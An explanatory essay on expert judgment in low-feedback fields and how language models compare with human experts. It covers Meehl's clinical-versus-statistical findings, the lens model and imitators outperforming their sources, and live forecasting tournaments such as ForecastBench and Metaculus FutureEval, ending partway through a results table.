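# Language models and human experts in fields where judgment gets little feedback

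## Judgment where feedback is weak, and how language models learn it

Expert judgment is an experienced person's assessment of a case that no formula can settle, such as whether a government will fall, how long a patient will live, or what the other side in a negotiation would accept. People usually acquire it through practice and correction, but in some fields correction is rare. An intelligence analyst may wait years to learn whether a warning was sound, and a negotiator rarely finds out how much more the other side would have conceded.

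Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text that people wrote, a good deal of which is experts discussing their fields. In several fields with weak feedback, these models now score close to the best humans. It is less clear from the scores whether a model weighs evidence well enough to be right about cases that nobody has answered for it, or repeats what experts say, including their errors.

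### Kind and wicked learning environments

In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where people get plentiful and accurate feedback linking each outcome to the judgment behind it, from wicked ones, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked environment, taken from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, was a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever at a very early stage. The physician believed the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he palpated patients' tongues before predicting typhoid, and his predictions always came true. He was spreading the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients, but each new case seemed to confirm his diagnostic skill.

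*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) restated the idea as a comparison between the setting where a person learns and the setting where that person later has to predict. The environment is kind if the two match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a personnel manager who hires on a test score can face a wicked environment for several reasons. If the firm turns away everyone who scores below 10, the manager never sees how the low scorers would have performed. If the firm gives its recruits excellent mentors, their success can make the test look more predictive than it is. If the best local graduates stop applying and the manager does not notice, past recruits are no longer a reliable guide to new ones. More experience may not fix any of these problems, because a larger sample with the same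 bias is still biased. Wickedness is also different from difficulty, since prediction can be harder in a kind environment with a lot of noise than in a mildly wicked one.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein were surprised to find that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition, since Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment and Klein the successes of experts such as fire commanders. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the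 first condition, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. Poker is regular enough despite the luck involved, because good bets pay off over time. An expert's confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is sound, because sound and unsound intuitions feel the same to the expert.

### How good the human standard is

Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts in a wicked field. He and Dan Gardner summarised it in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists on matters such as inflation, elections and war, then compared them with what happened. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Experts who applied one big idea everywhere,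 and who liked the words "certain" and "impossible", did worse than chance. Those who drew on many sources and hedged did better than chance, and sometimes better than the extrapolation rule, but formal statistical models beat both groups.

Commentators have often reduced this to the claim that experts know no more than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, rejected that claim and reported evidence against it. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, but not at predicting which borders would shift. Kahneman and Klein's description of long-term political forecasting as "simply impossible" therefore looks too strong, though the evidence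 is thin. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think.

The older and larger body of work concerns predictions about individual people. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas on outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas predicted better in almost every study. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the earliest of these studies, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. Burgess compared his totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep parole, they were right about 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared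 with 86 percent for Burgess. When they predicted that a man would break it, they were right about 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Burgess. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method gave a prediction for every man.

Later work did not overturn the result. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein counted 63 studies in which the formula did better, 8 in which the clinicians did, and 65 that showed no difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview. They do worse largely because they are inconsistent, often judging the same case differently on two occasions. Even a statistical model of a clinician's own past judgments (judgmental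 bootstrapping) usually predicts more accurately than that clinician.

Recht points out that Meehl's comparison of clinicians with statistical rules covers only questions with a few possible outcomes, gives both the same machine-readable data, and scores them on averages. Meehl knew that a clinician might notice something missing from the data. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl replied that a clinician who is good at spotting such exceptions should still have the better average. Recht answers that once everybody agrees to score by averages, a rule fitted to past averages wins almost by definition. Meehl himself thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

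In political forecasting or psychiatric prognosis, therefore, a model reported to "match experts" can still be fairly inaccurate. A simple formula or a base rate (how often the event happens in general) may be a harder standard to meet.

### Three kinds of training

Imitation training comes first. Developers show a model a stretch of existing text and have it assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. They then adjust the model to give more probability to the one that actually followed, and repeat this over an enormous quantity of text.

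Developers score a language model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why. Suppose developers rewarded the probability itself, and one of two answers is right eight times in ten. A model that gives the answers 80 and 20 percent would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (the supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term). A model that gives the likelier answer 100 percent would average 0.8, so training would favour false certainty. With a logarithm, a model that gives 100 percent to a wrong answer receives an infinite penalty, and it scores best on average by giving the likelier answer 80 percent.

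Imitation training rewards a model for representing its uncertainty accurately, but that uncertainty is about what text comes next. If an analyst wrote in 2010 that a regime would last another decade, training rewards the model for predicting that sentence, whether or not the regime lasted. The training text also includes later newspapers that report what happened, but nothing in the procedure labels those reports as corrections of the analyst's forecast.

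Developers next tune the model on human ratings. People compare or grade the model's answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those grades. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This stage does much to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. In a wicked field, however, the rater usually does not know the outcome either and can only reward an answer that sounds right. Yudkowsky argues more generally in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system that faithfully learns their ratings also learns those errors.

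Outcome training rewards a model for being right about the world or for succeeding at a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests, solving a mathematics problem or winning a game. It works best where checking is quick and easy, which means in kind environments. Developers can also apply it to forecasts if they have questions whose answers are already known.

The leading models of 2026 have had all three stages of training. "Imitation-trained" therefore describes only their base, and a high score is not enough to tell which stage produced it. The two-settings idea still fits them fairly well. A model learns from a library of text and from many checkable exercises, and then somebody asks it about a live case in politics or medicine. The library is a filtered sample, much like the personnel manager's, because it holds the negotiations that somebody wrote up and the diagnoses that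 somebody thought worth publishing. Whether skill from the exercises carries over to the live case is an empirical question.

The question also matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because training may correct some errors and not others. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so improving systems converge on similar abilities, while the goals those abilities serve can still vary. Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back" when a prediction is wrong, but a wrong goal that happens to fit the training cases gets no such correction. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes the other side, arguing that judging outcomes is easier to learn than producing them, since reward models are often far smaller and easier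 to train than the models they grade. Wicked fields don't fit neatly into either half of Soares's argument. A forecast about a war has a right answer, unlike a choice of goals, but the answer is seldom known in time to correct anyone. In such fields, a system might instead learn judgment, and perhaps values, by imitating people. Yudkowsky doubts that imitation can go very far, because words record only the surface of human thought and the rest never enters the data. Strong results in wicked fields would weaken that doubt about judgment, but they would not show that a system has the goals its makers intended.

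### Scoring a judgment

Three measures recur in the studies. The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast on question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. As with the logarithmic score, forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For events that happen 80 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 0.8 averages 0.16, one who says 1 averages 0.20, and one who says 0.5 averages 0.25. Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. If one patient in ten dies within a year, a doctor who says 10 percent for every patient averages 0.09, which is better than the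 0.16 above, without distinguishing between patients at all.

That doctor is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Weather forecasters are very well calibrated, which Gardner and Tetlock attribute to explicit predictions and prompt, clear feedback. Political experts are poorly calibrated. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview by Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock named serious overconfidence as the major finding of his study.

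The AUC (area under the curve) measures the ability the doctor lacked. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome got a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It does not measure calibration. A doctor who gave a 2 percent risk of death to every patient who later died, and 1 percent to every survivor, would have an AUC of 1 but would mislead any family told those risks.

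### What the score is measured against

These numbers mean little unless we know what counted as a right judgment. Researchers have used three standards: what later happened, what experts think, and who won.

Comparing a model's judgment with a later outcome is the strictest test, provided that the model could not have read about the outcome in its training data. The test can still mislead when the judgment influences the outcome. The physician who predicted typhoid in patients he was unknowingly infecting would have had an excellent Brier score, because his examinations caused the cases he predicted.

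Expert opinion is easier to get than data on outcomes, and for many questions it is the only standard available. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers in Klein's tradition, who study experts in the field, most often identify them by the judgment of their peers. That is reasonable for fire captains, whose colleagues see how the fires turn out. In a wicked field, where feedback is poor or misleading, the experts may share an error, and a model trained on their writing will repeat it and be marked correct when graded against their opinion.

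A win in a game or negotiation is a real result that no panel has to certify. It shows success against particular opponents under particular rules. An observer may credit the win to insight into people when it came from patience or fast calculation.

Any test needs one of these keys, so the questions with the weakest feedback are tested least. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined historical long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to score. It noted that even a precise forecast can be uncheckable if the data are secret or no longer collected. In 1997 Tetlock asked about the risk of nuclear war over the next 100 years, and nobody can finish scoring those answers until 2097. Researchers prefer precise questions that resolve within months, which give forecasters better feedback than the field usually does. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from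 the Good Judgment Project*, about the team that Tetlock entered in a US intelligence forecasting tournament, reports that the best forecasters also benefited from training in probability and from working in teams, which few pundits have. Tournament results, for both people and models, therefore come from the parts of world politics where feedback is better.

There are three possible explanations for the models' scores, and each makes different predictions. The first is that models have transferable judgment, meaning they weigh evidence well enough to be right on new cases. If so, their scores should hold up on events later than their training data, and they should sometimes be right where the experts are wrong. The second is that models fluently imitate what experts say or have already concluded. If so, they should do best when scored against expert opinion, repeat the experts' characteristic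 mistakes, and do worse when a case has no close published precedent or when they are scored against an outcome that the experts did not foresee. A high score against expert opinion does not distinguish between these two explanations because it fits both equally well.

On the third reading, models have judgment on some tasks and imitate it on others, often within one field. Human expertise can be uneven in a similar way. Drawing on a review by James Shanteau, Kahneman and Klein observed that nurses, physicians and auditors appear among both the professions with proven expertise and those without it, depending on the task. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. They called this fractionated expertise and thought it was the rule among professionals. If models are like that, a strong result on one task is weak evidence about a related task, and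 evaluators have to test each one, because neither the model's fluency nor its confidence will show where its judgment is reliable.

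## Theory of how an imitator can outperform the experts it copies

By 2023, AI had caught up with people on many benchmarks, largely by learning to predict what they would do. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) asks whether human performance is therefore a ceiling for AI. Psychologists had already found, using much simpler imitators, that a copy often outperforms the expert. Their explanation depends on what kind of mistakes the expert makes, and much of the later theory about language models builds on it.

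### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Fitting a formula of the kind Meehl compared with clinicians usually requires records of outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, considered a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates over the telephone how likely callers are to attempt suicide, but only occasionally learns what happened to them. Goldberg proposed fitting the formula to the psychologist's own estimates instead.

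The method, judgmental bootstrapping, starts with the psychologist's ratings of many past callers and the facts known about each, such as the number of earlier attempts and whether the caller had a weapon. A linear regression finds the weighted sum of those facts that best matches the ratings. This formula then replaces the psychologist's rating for each new caller. The regression uses no data on what happened to the callers. The formula can still outperform the psychologist because it always gives the same facts the same rating, while the psychologist's judgment suffers from boredom, tiredness or illness. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) traces the idea back to 1923 and counts unreliability among the major causes of inaccurate forecasts.

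Goldberg tested the method on judgments that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used the results of a personality questionnaire to rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The formulas, one fitted to each psychologist's ratings, averaged 0.31, and 25 of them were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

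The improvement was small, however. A weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so imitating the experts achieved only about a sixth of the improvement that fitting to the diagnoses did. The diagnoses were themselves expert opinions, which makes this a weaker test than one against later outcomes.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who treated a judgment and the thing judged as two functions of the same cues. The cues are like a lens between the judge and the world. The equation is

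rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The term on the left, rₐ, is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the truth. Rₛ is the judge's consistency, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's judgments. G, called matching, is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and it equals 1 if both weight the cues in the same proportions.

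C is the correlation between the part of the truth that the weighted sums of cues fail to predict and the part of the judgments that they fail to predict. It is positive if the judge knows something relevant that is not on the list of cues, or combines the listed cues in a valid way that a weighted sum cannot express.

If C is zero, the second half of the equation is zero. A judge with matching of 0.9 and consistency of 0.8, in an environment with predictability of 0.7, then has a validity of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. A model of this judge applies the same weights with perfect consistency, so Rₛ becomes 1 and validity rises to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The model has no information that the judge lacked, and does better because it removes the judge's inconsistency.

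The model of the judge also drops any knowledge that C represents. With the other numbers unchanged, C would have to exceed about 0.29 before the judge beat the model. Most measured values are far below that. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments; the published version (2008) counts 249 environments. Mean matching was 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and C 0.05. The judges' validity averaged 0.55, compared with an estimated 0.64 for models of them.

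Those averages probably overstate the models' advantage. About four in five of the environments were laboratory tasks, often with two or three cues that the experimenter had chosen, and Karelaia and Hogarth often assumed C was zero when a paper gave no value for it. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, and it was higher when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves. Models had less of an advantage when the judges were experts and when judges had to find or infer the cues. Both situations resemble a consulting room or a negotiation more than a list of numbers does.

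Even so, Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that the method slightly improves judgments under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use it blindly where outcomes are missing or vague. Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment in which the correct answers deliberately followed a rule other than a weighted sum. After long practice with feedback, one participant reached a validity of 0.84, while a weighted sum fitted to that participant's answers reached 0.89.

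The gain may depend little on capturing how a particular expert weighs evidence. In 1972 the psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested that any weighted sum might be expected to beat human judges as long as each weight had the right sign. His *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reported that even equal weights predicted better than clinical intuition. On this account, the expert mainly contributes knowledge of which facts matter and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, and the formula combines them the same way every time.

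### Averaging many experts

A language model learns from a great many people, whose errors can cancel out. Suppose that each expert's estimate is the truth, plus an error b that all the experts share, plus a personal error with variance s² that is independent of everyone else's. Averaging n experts leaves the shared error untouched and divides the variance of the personal errors by n:

Mean squared error = b² + s²/n

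If b is 0.1 and s is 0.2, one expert has a mean squared error of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The average of ten experts has an error of 0.01 + 0.004 = 0.014, and the average of a hundred has 0.0104, but adding more experts can't bring it below 0.01. If the experts read the same newspapers and went to the same schools, their personal errors are not independent, and the average improves more slowly as experts are added.

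Goldberg's data fit the pattern. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a validity of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. Fitting a formula to that average did not improve validity (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The best individual psychologist, at 0.39, beat the averaged ratings. Goldberg also quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model fitted to their judgments will also give it the wrong weight.

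### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model trained only by imitation can outperform the best of the people who produced its data, which Goldberg's average failed to do. They proved that exact imitation never can if each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do as a group, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best.

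A model can outperform the experts it copies if we change how its answers are picked. A setting called temperature controls how the program uses the model's probabilities to choose the next piece of text. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each option with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely option. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 40 percent of players in some position choose a good move, and the rest divide equally between two bad ones. A model that copies them plays the good move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1, about 47 percent at 0.5, 90 percent at 0.1, and every time near zero.

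Low temperature therefore works like a vote among the experts in which the most popular answer wins. Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature lets a model beat its best source if and only if always giving the most popular answer would beat that source. This can happen with a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes errs at random, or with a group whose members know different things. Suppose ten experts answer a question with four options, and one knows the answer while nine guess. The correct answer gets 32.5 percent of the votes on average and each wrong one gets 22.5 percent, so with enough data the model learns the right answer. But if the nine share a misconception and all choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins with 90 percent of the votes.

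To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess website, written out as lists of moves. The data did not include the board, the rules or any player's rating. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training games. At a temperature of 1, they had no such advantage.

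Most of the gain came from a few positions. According to the chess engine Stockfish, near-zero temperature raised the winning chances of the model trained on the weakest players by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves but lose through occasional blunders, which the vote removes if different players blunder in different ways.

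The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Their finding that moves in common positions varied less in the data from stronger players supports this. The experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that a small model could not learn to play much better than 1500 without being given the board position.

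Chess is also a favourable case because players soon find out when they have blundered, so they are less likely to keep sharing a false belief about it. Zhang and colleagues add that their result doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, because the model only removes errors.

### Combining what different experts know

People who are not experts on a subject often share misconceptions about it, and voting cannot correct them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied other ways an imitator can outperform the experts it copies in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about others, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Voting worked well when the experts' errors were independent. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts who each knew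 only 20 percent of the facts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

A model can also learn from whoever knows the subject, which Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. It doesn't need labels for who is reliable, but the experts who are better on a question must also tend to write about it more. With enough simulated experts, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. But these experts stayed unusually close to what they knew. Even in the least restrained version, they left out about four in five of the facts in areas where they knew nothing. Lawyers may write mostly about law, but where nobody learns who was right about a war or an election, people's knowledge has less influence on whether they write about it.

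The hardest task was to answer questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in and another might know that country's currency, and the model has to name the currency. Models got 34 percent of such questions right, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts. When they wrote out the intermediate step, they got more than 60 percent. The models were small, so these figures are weak evidence of what the leading systems of 2026 can do. But they show that an imitator can remove noise from known answers more easily than it can combine knowledge to reach new ones. Judging a new case in medicine or politics is more like combining knowledge.

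### Whether predicting text demands more than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) starts from the training task rather than the experts' answers. He argues that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product alone, a system would have to factorise it, which is far harder.

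Less artificial text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a results section report what they observed, but a predictor has to anticipate it. A journalist can describe yesterday's events without having been able to foresee them. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to predict that person's mistakes and act them out without being prone to them herself.

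This is compatible with Yudkowsky's doubt that imitation can go very far, because a task can require an ability that the available text does little to teach. In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he said he was answering the specific argument that AI trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the text. The examples refute that argument, but several commenters objected that a task's difficulty shows little about how well a system will learn it. One saw no reason to think that existing designs, at a realistic size and with a realistic amount of data, could ever predict so well. Yudkowsky himself said that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, would obviously not factorise large numbers. A model with limited capacity can reduce its total error more by getting slightly better at common kinds of text than by mastering a rare and very hard kind.

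The example of news stories matters most for fields with weak feedback, because predicting the news before it happens is forecasting. But training on old news does not necessarily teach forecasting. If a hundred articles report the result of an election, a model can predict what the hundredth says using what it learned from the other ninety-nine. It has to forecast only when nothing it has already trained on reveals the result, and ordinary imitation training does not arrange the text to ensure that.

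*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that learning to predict people is enough in principle to surpass them. It treats whether present methods and data are enough as a separate question. It also notes that AI has begun to produce new mathematics, which shows that AI can do more than repeat its sources. But developers can check mathematical answers and train on the results, so these achievements do not show how far prediction alone would have gone. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a training objective does not describe how the trained system works. Calling a model a text predictor is therefore a weak reason to dismiss it, but the objective also does not show which abilities the model has acquired.

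### Predictions for fields with weak feedback

The theory predicts that imitation will help most where experts are noisy. If clinicians judge the same case differently on different days, or forecasters disagree for reasons particular to each, a model trained on their writing could beat the typical expert, and sometimes the best one, without any insight they lacked.

The theory predicts no gain where experts share an error, as they may in a wicked environment. More text from the same profession would not help, and scoring the model against expert opinion would hide that error. In the earlier numerical example, an imitator that had learned the average opinion of a very large group of experts would have a squared error of 0.01 against the truth. Scored against that average instead, the imitator would have an error of zero and appear to have perfect judgment, while a typical expert would have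 an error of 0.04.

A model that imitates experts should also fail to recover what they perceived but never wrote down. A doctor may respond to how a patient looks, and a negotiator to a pause before an answer. If the written record contains only the conclusion, the model can learn how often experts reach that conclusion in cases that look similar on paper, but not what set this case apart. The model should therefore do worst against experts who meet the person, and better against experts who work from the same written summary it does.

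These limits apply when a model only imitates. Training on outcomes can correct an error that the experts share if the outcomes contradict it. Adding planning to imitation, as the Diplomacy-playing program Cicero did, can let a program find moves that the people it learned from would not have chosen.

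## Live forecasting tournaments against the best human forecasters

In a forecasting tournament, people and models give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score their accuracy as the outcomes become known, so merely sounding like an expert doesn't help. In 2024 the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than any model. By summer 2026, the organisers of two leading tournaments could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the best people and the best AI systems.

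### How backtests leak answers

Waiting for events takes months, so many researchers run backtests instead. They give a model questions about past events and have it forecast as if it were an earlier date. The test is fair only if the model has no information from after that date, but it can get such information through training or search.

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text is supposed to end. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that these dates are estimates based on the first stage of training, and that later stages may add newer information. Most forecasting systems also look up news, and a search restricted to pages from before an election may still return an article with the wrong date, or an old page that somebody updated after the result. Developers can also rerun a backtest until some version of their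 system does well, which they can't do when the answers don't exist yet.

Early claims that models had caught up with people relied on backtests or small samples. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd. The system beat the crowd only after its developers applied a statistical correction to its probabilities but not to the crowd's, which improved its score from 0.0999. Misdated search results may also have helped it, and the result did not hold up when Danny Halawi, one of ForecastBench's creators, tried a different set of questions in September 2024. Another study from 2024 found that 12 models combined could rival a human crowd, but Karger and colleagues note that it had too few questions to show much.

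Backtests have since become more careful. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used four barriers against leaks of later information: a date limit on the search engine, a second model that removes search results containing leaks, a date limit on the data tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. An audit still found leaks in 1.5 percent of the search results that got through. If leaks were independent, a run that kept 30 results would have about a 36 percent chance of including at least one, although not every leak gives away the answer.

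Backtests have an advantage for comparing versions of one system, because every version can face the same questions on the same date. Some researchers reduce leakage by confining the system to a fixed collection of documents, but then it can't find anything they failed to collect. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) instead lets a system search an archive and the live web as it answers 287 past questions, with both limited to what was published before the forecast date. Live tournaments are still the cleaner evidence for comparing systems with people.

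### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which Tetlock helped to create. It releases new questions every two weeks about events that are still undecided. Dataset questions are made by applying templates to regularly updated statistics, for example whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score gives the two types equal weight.

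In summer 2024 the institute gave 200 of the questions to superforecasters and to members of the public. Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best model's, by a gap that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two were equally accurate (p < 0.001). The best models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, were about as accurate as the public's median forecast.

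The institute has not polled superforecasters since then, so comparing them with newer models means comparing scores on different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for this with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For market questions, it uses the market's own Brier score to measure difficulty. For dataset questions, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy, the question's difficulty, and chance, and estimates accuracy and difficulty together from all forecasters' scores. Lower Brier scores are better, but after the adjustment a raw score of 0.10 on hard questions can rank ahead of 0.08 on easy ones.

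The comparison with superforecasters is therefore indirect and relies on other models. Suppose superforecasters beat model A by 0.020 on the questions they shared in 2024, and model B later beats model A by 0.015 on newer questions. Model B would then be 0.005 behind the superforecasters, even though they never answered the same question. If each measured gap has a standard error of 0.005, the inferred gap has a standard error of about 0.007, which is larger than the gap itself. The inference also assumes that model A is equally good, relative to the superforecasters and model B, at both sets of questions.

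By October 2025, the best model trailed superforecasters by a modest margin. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a score of 0.101 for that model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower scores are better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so superforecasters achieved 68 percent of the possible improvement over that baseline and GPT-4.5 achieved 60 percent. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. GPT-4.5's score somewhat overstates its forecasting ability, because the model had access to market prices and mostly repeated them.

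Extrapolating the trend, Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A January 2026 update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), reported a gap of 0.017 and gave the same central date.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, a few months earlier than expected. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in the comparison with superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would appear about 41 percent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15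 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These p-values don't show that any of the systems equals superforecasters, because a small real difference could easily produce them too. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for these questions, which includes systems once 225 of their questions have resolved. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while looking up figures and calculating base rates helps on dataset questions. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no model had done before.

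The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In mid-November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July result when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus compares bots with people who answer the same questions at about the same time. In its FutureEval tournament, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, face the ten best bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describe the early 2026 season, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on the other 198, so none could qualify through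 good luck on the questions used for the comparison.

The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes and could not see what the professionals had written. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two. If the event happened, the head-to-head score is

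Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the event did not happen, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave that it would not. For example, if the professionals gave 80 percent to something that happened and the bots gave it 65 percent, the score is 100 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.80), or about −21. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the professionals did better. The last column below converts the averages back into ratios of probabilities.

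| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval | Probability bots gave to what happened, relative to professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11 percent lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9 percent lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16 percent lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18 percent lower |
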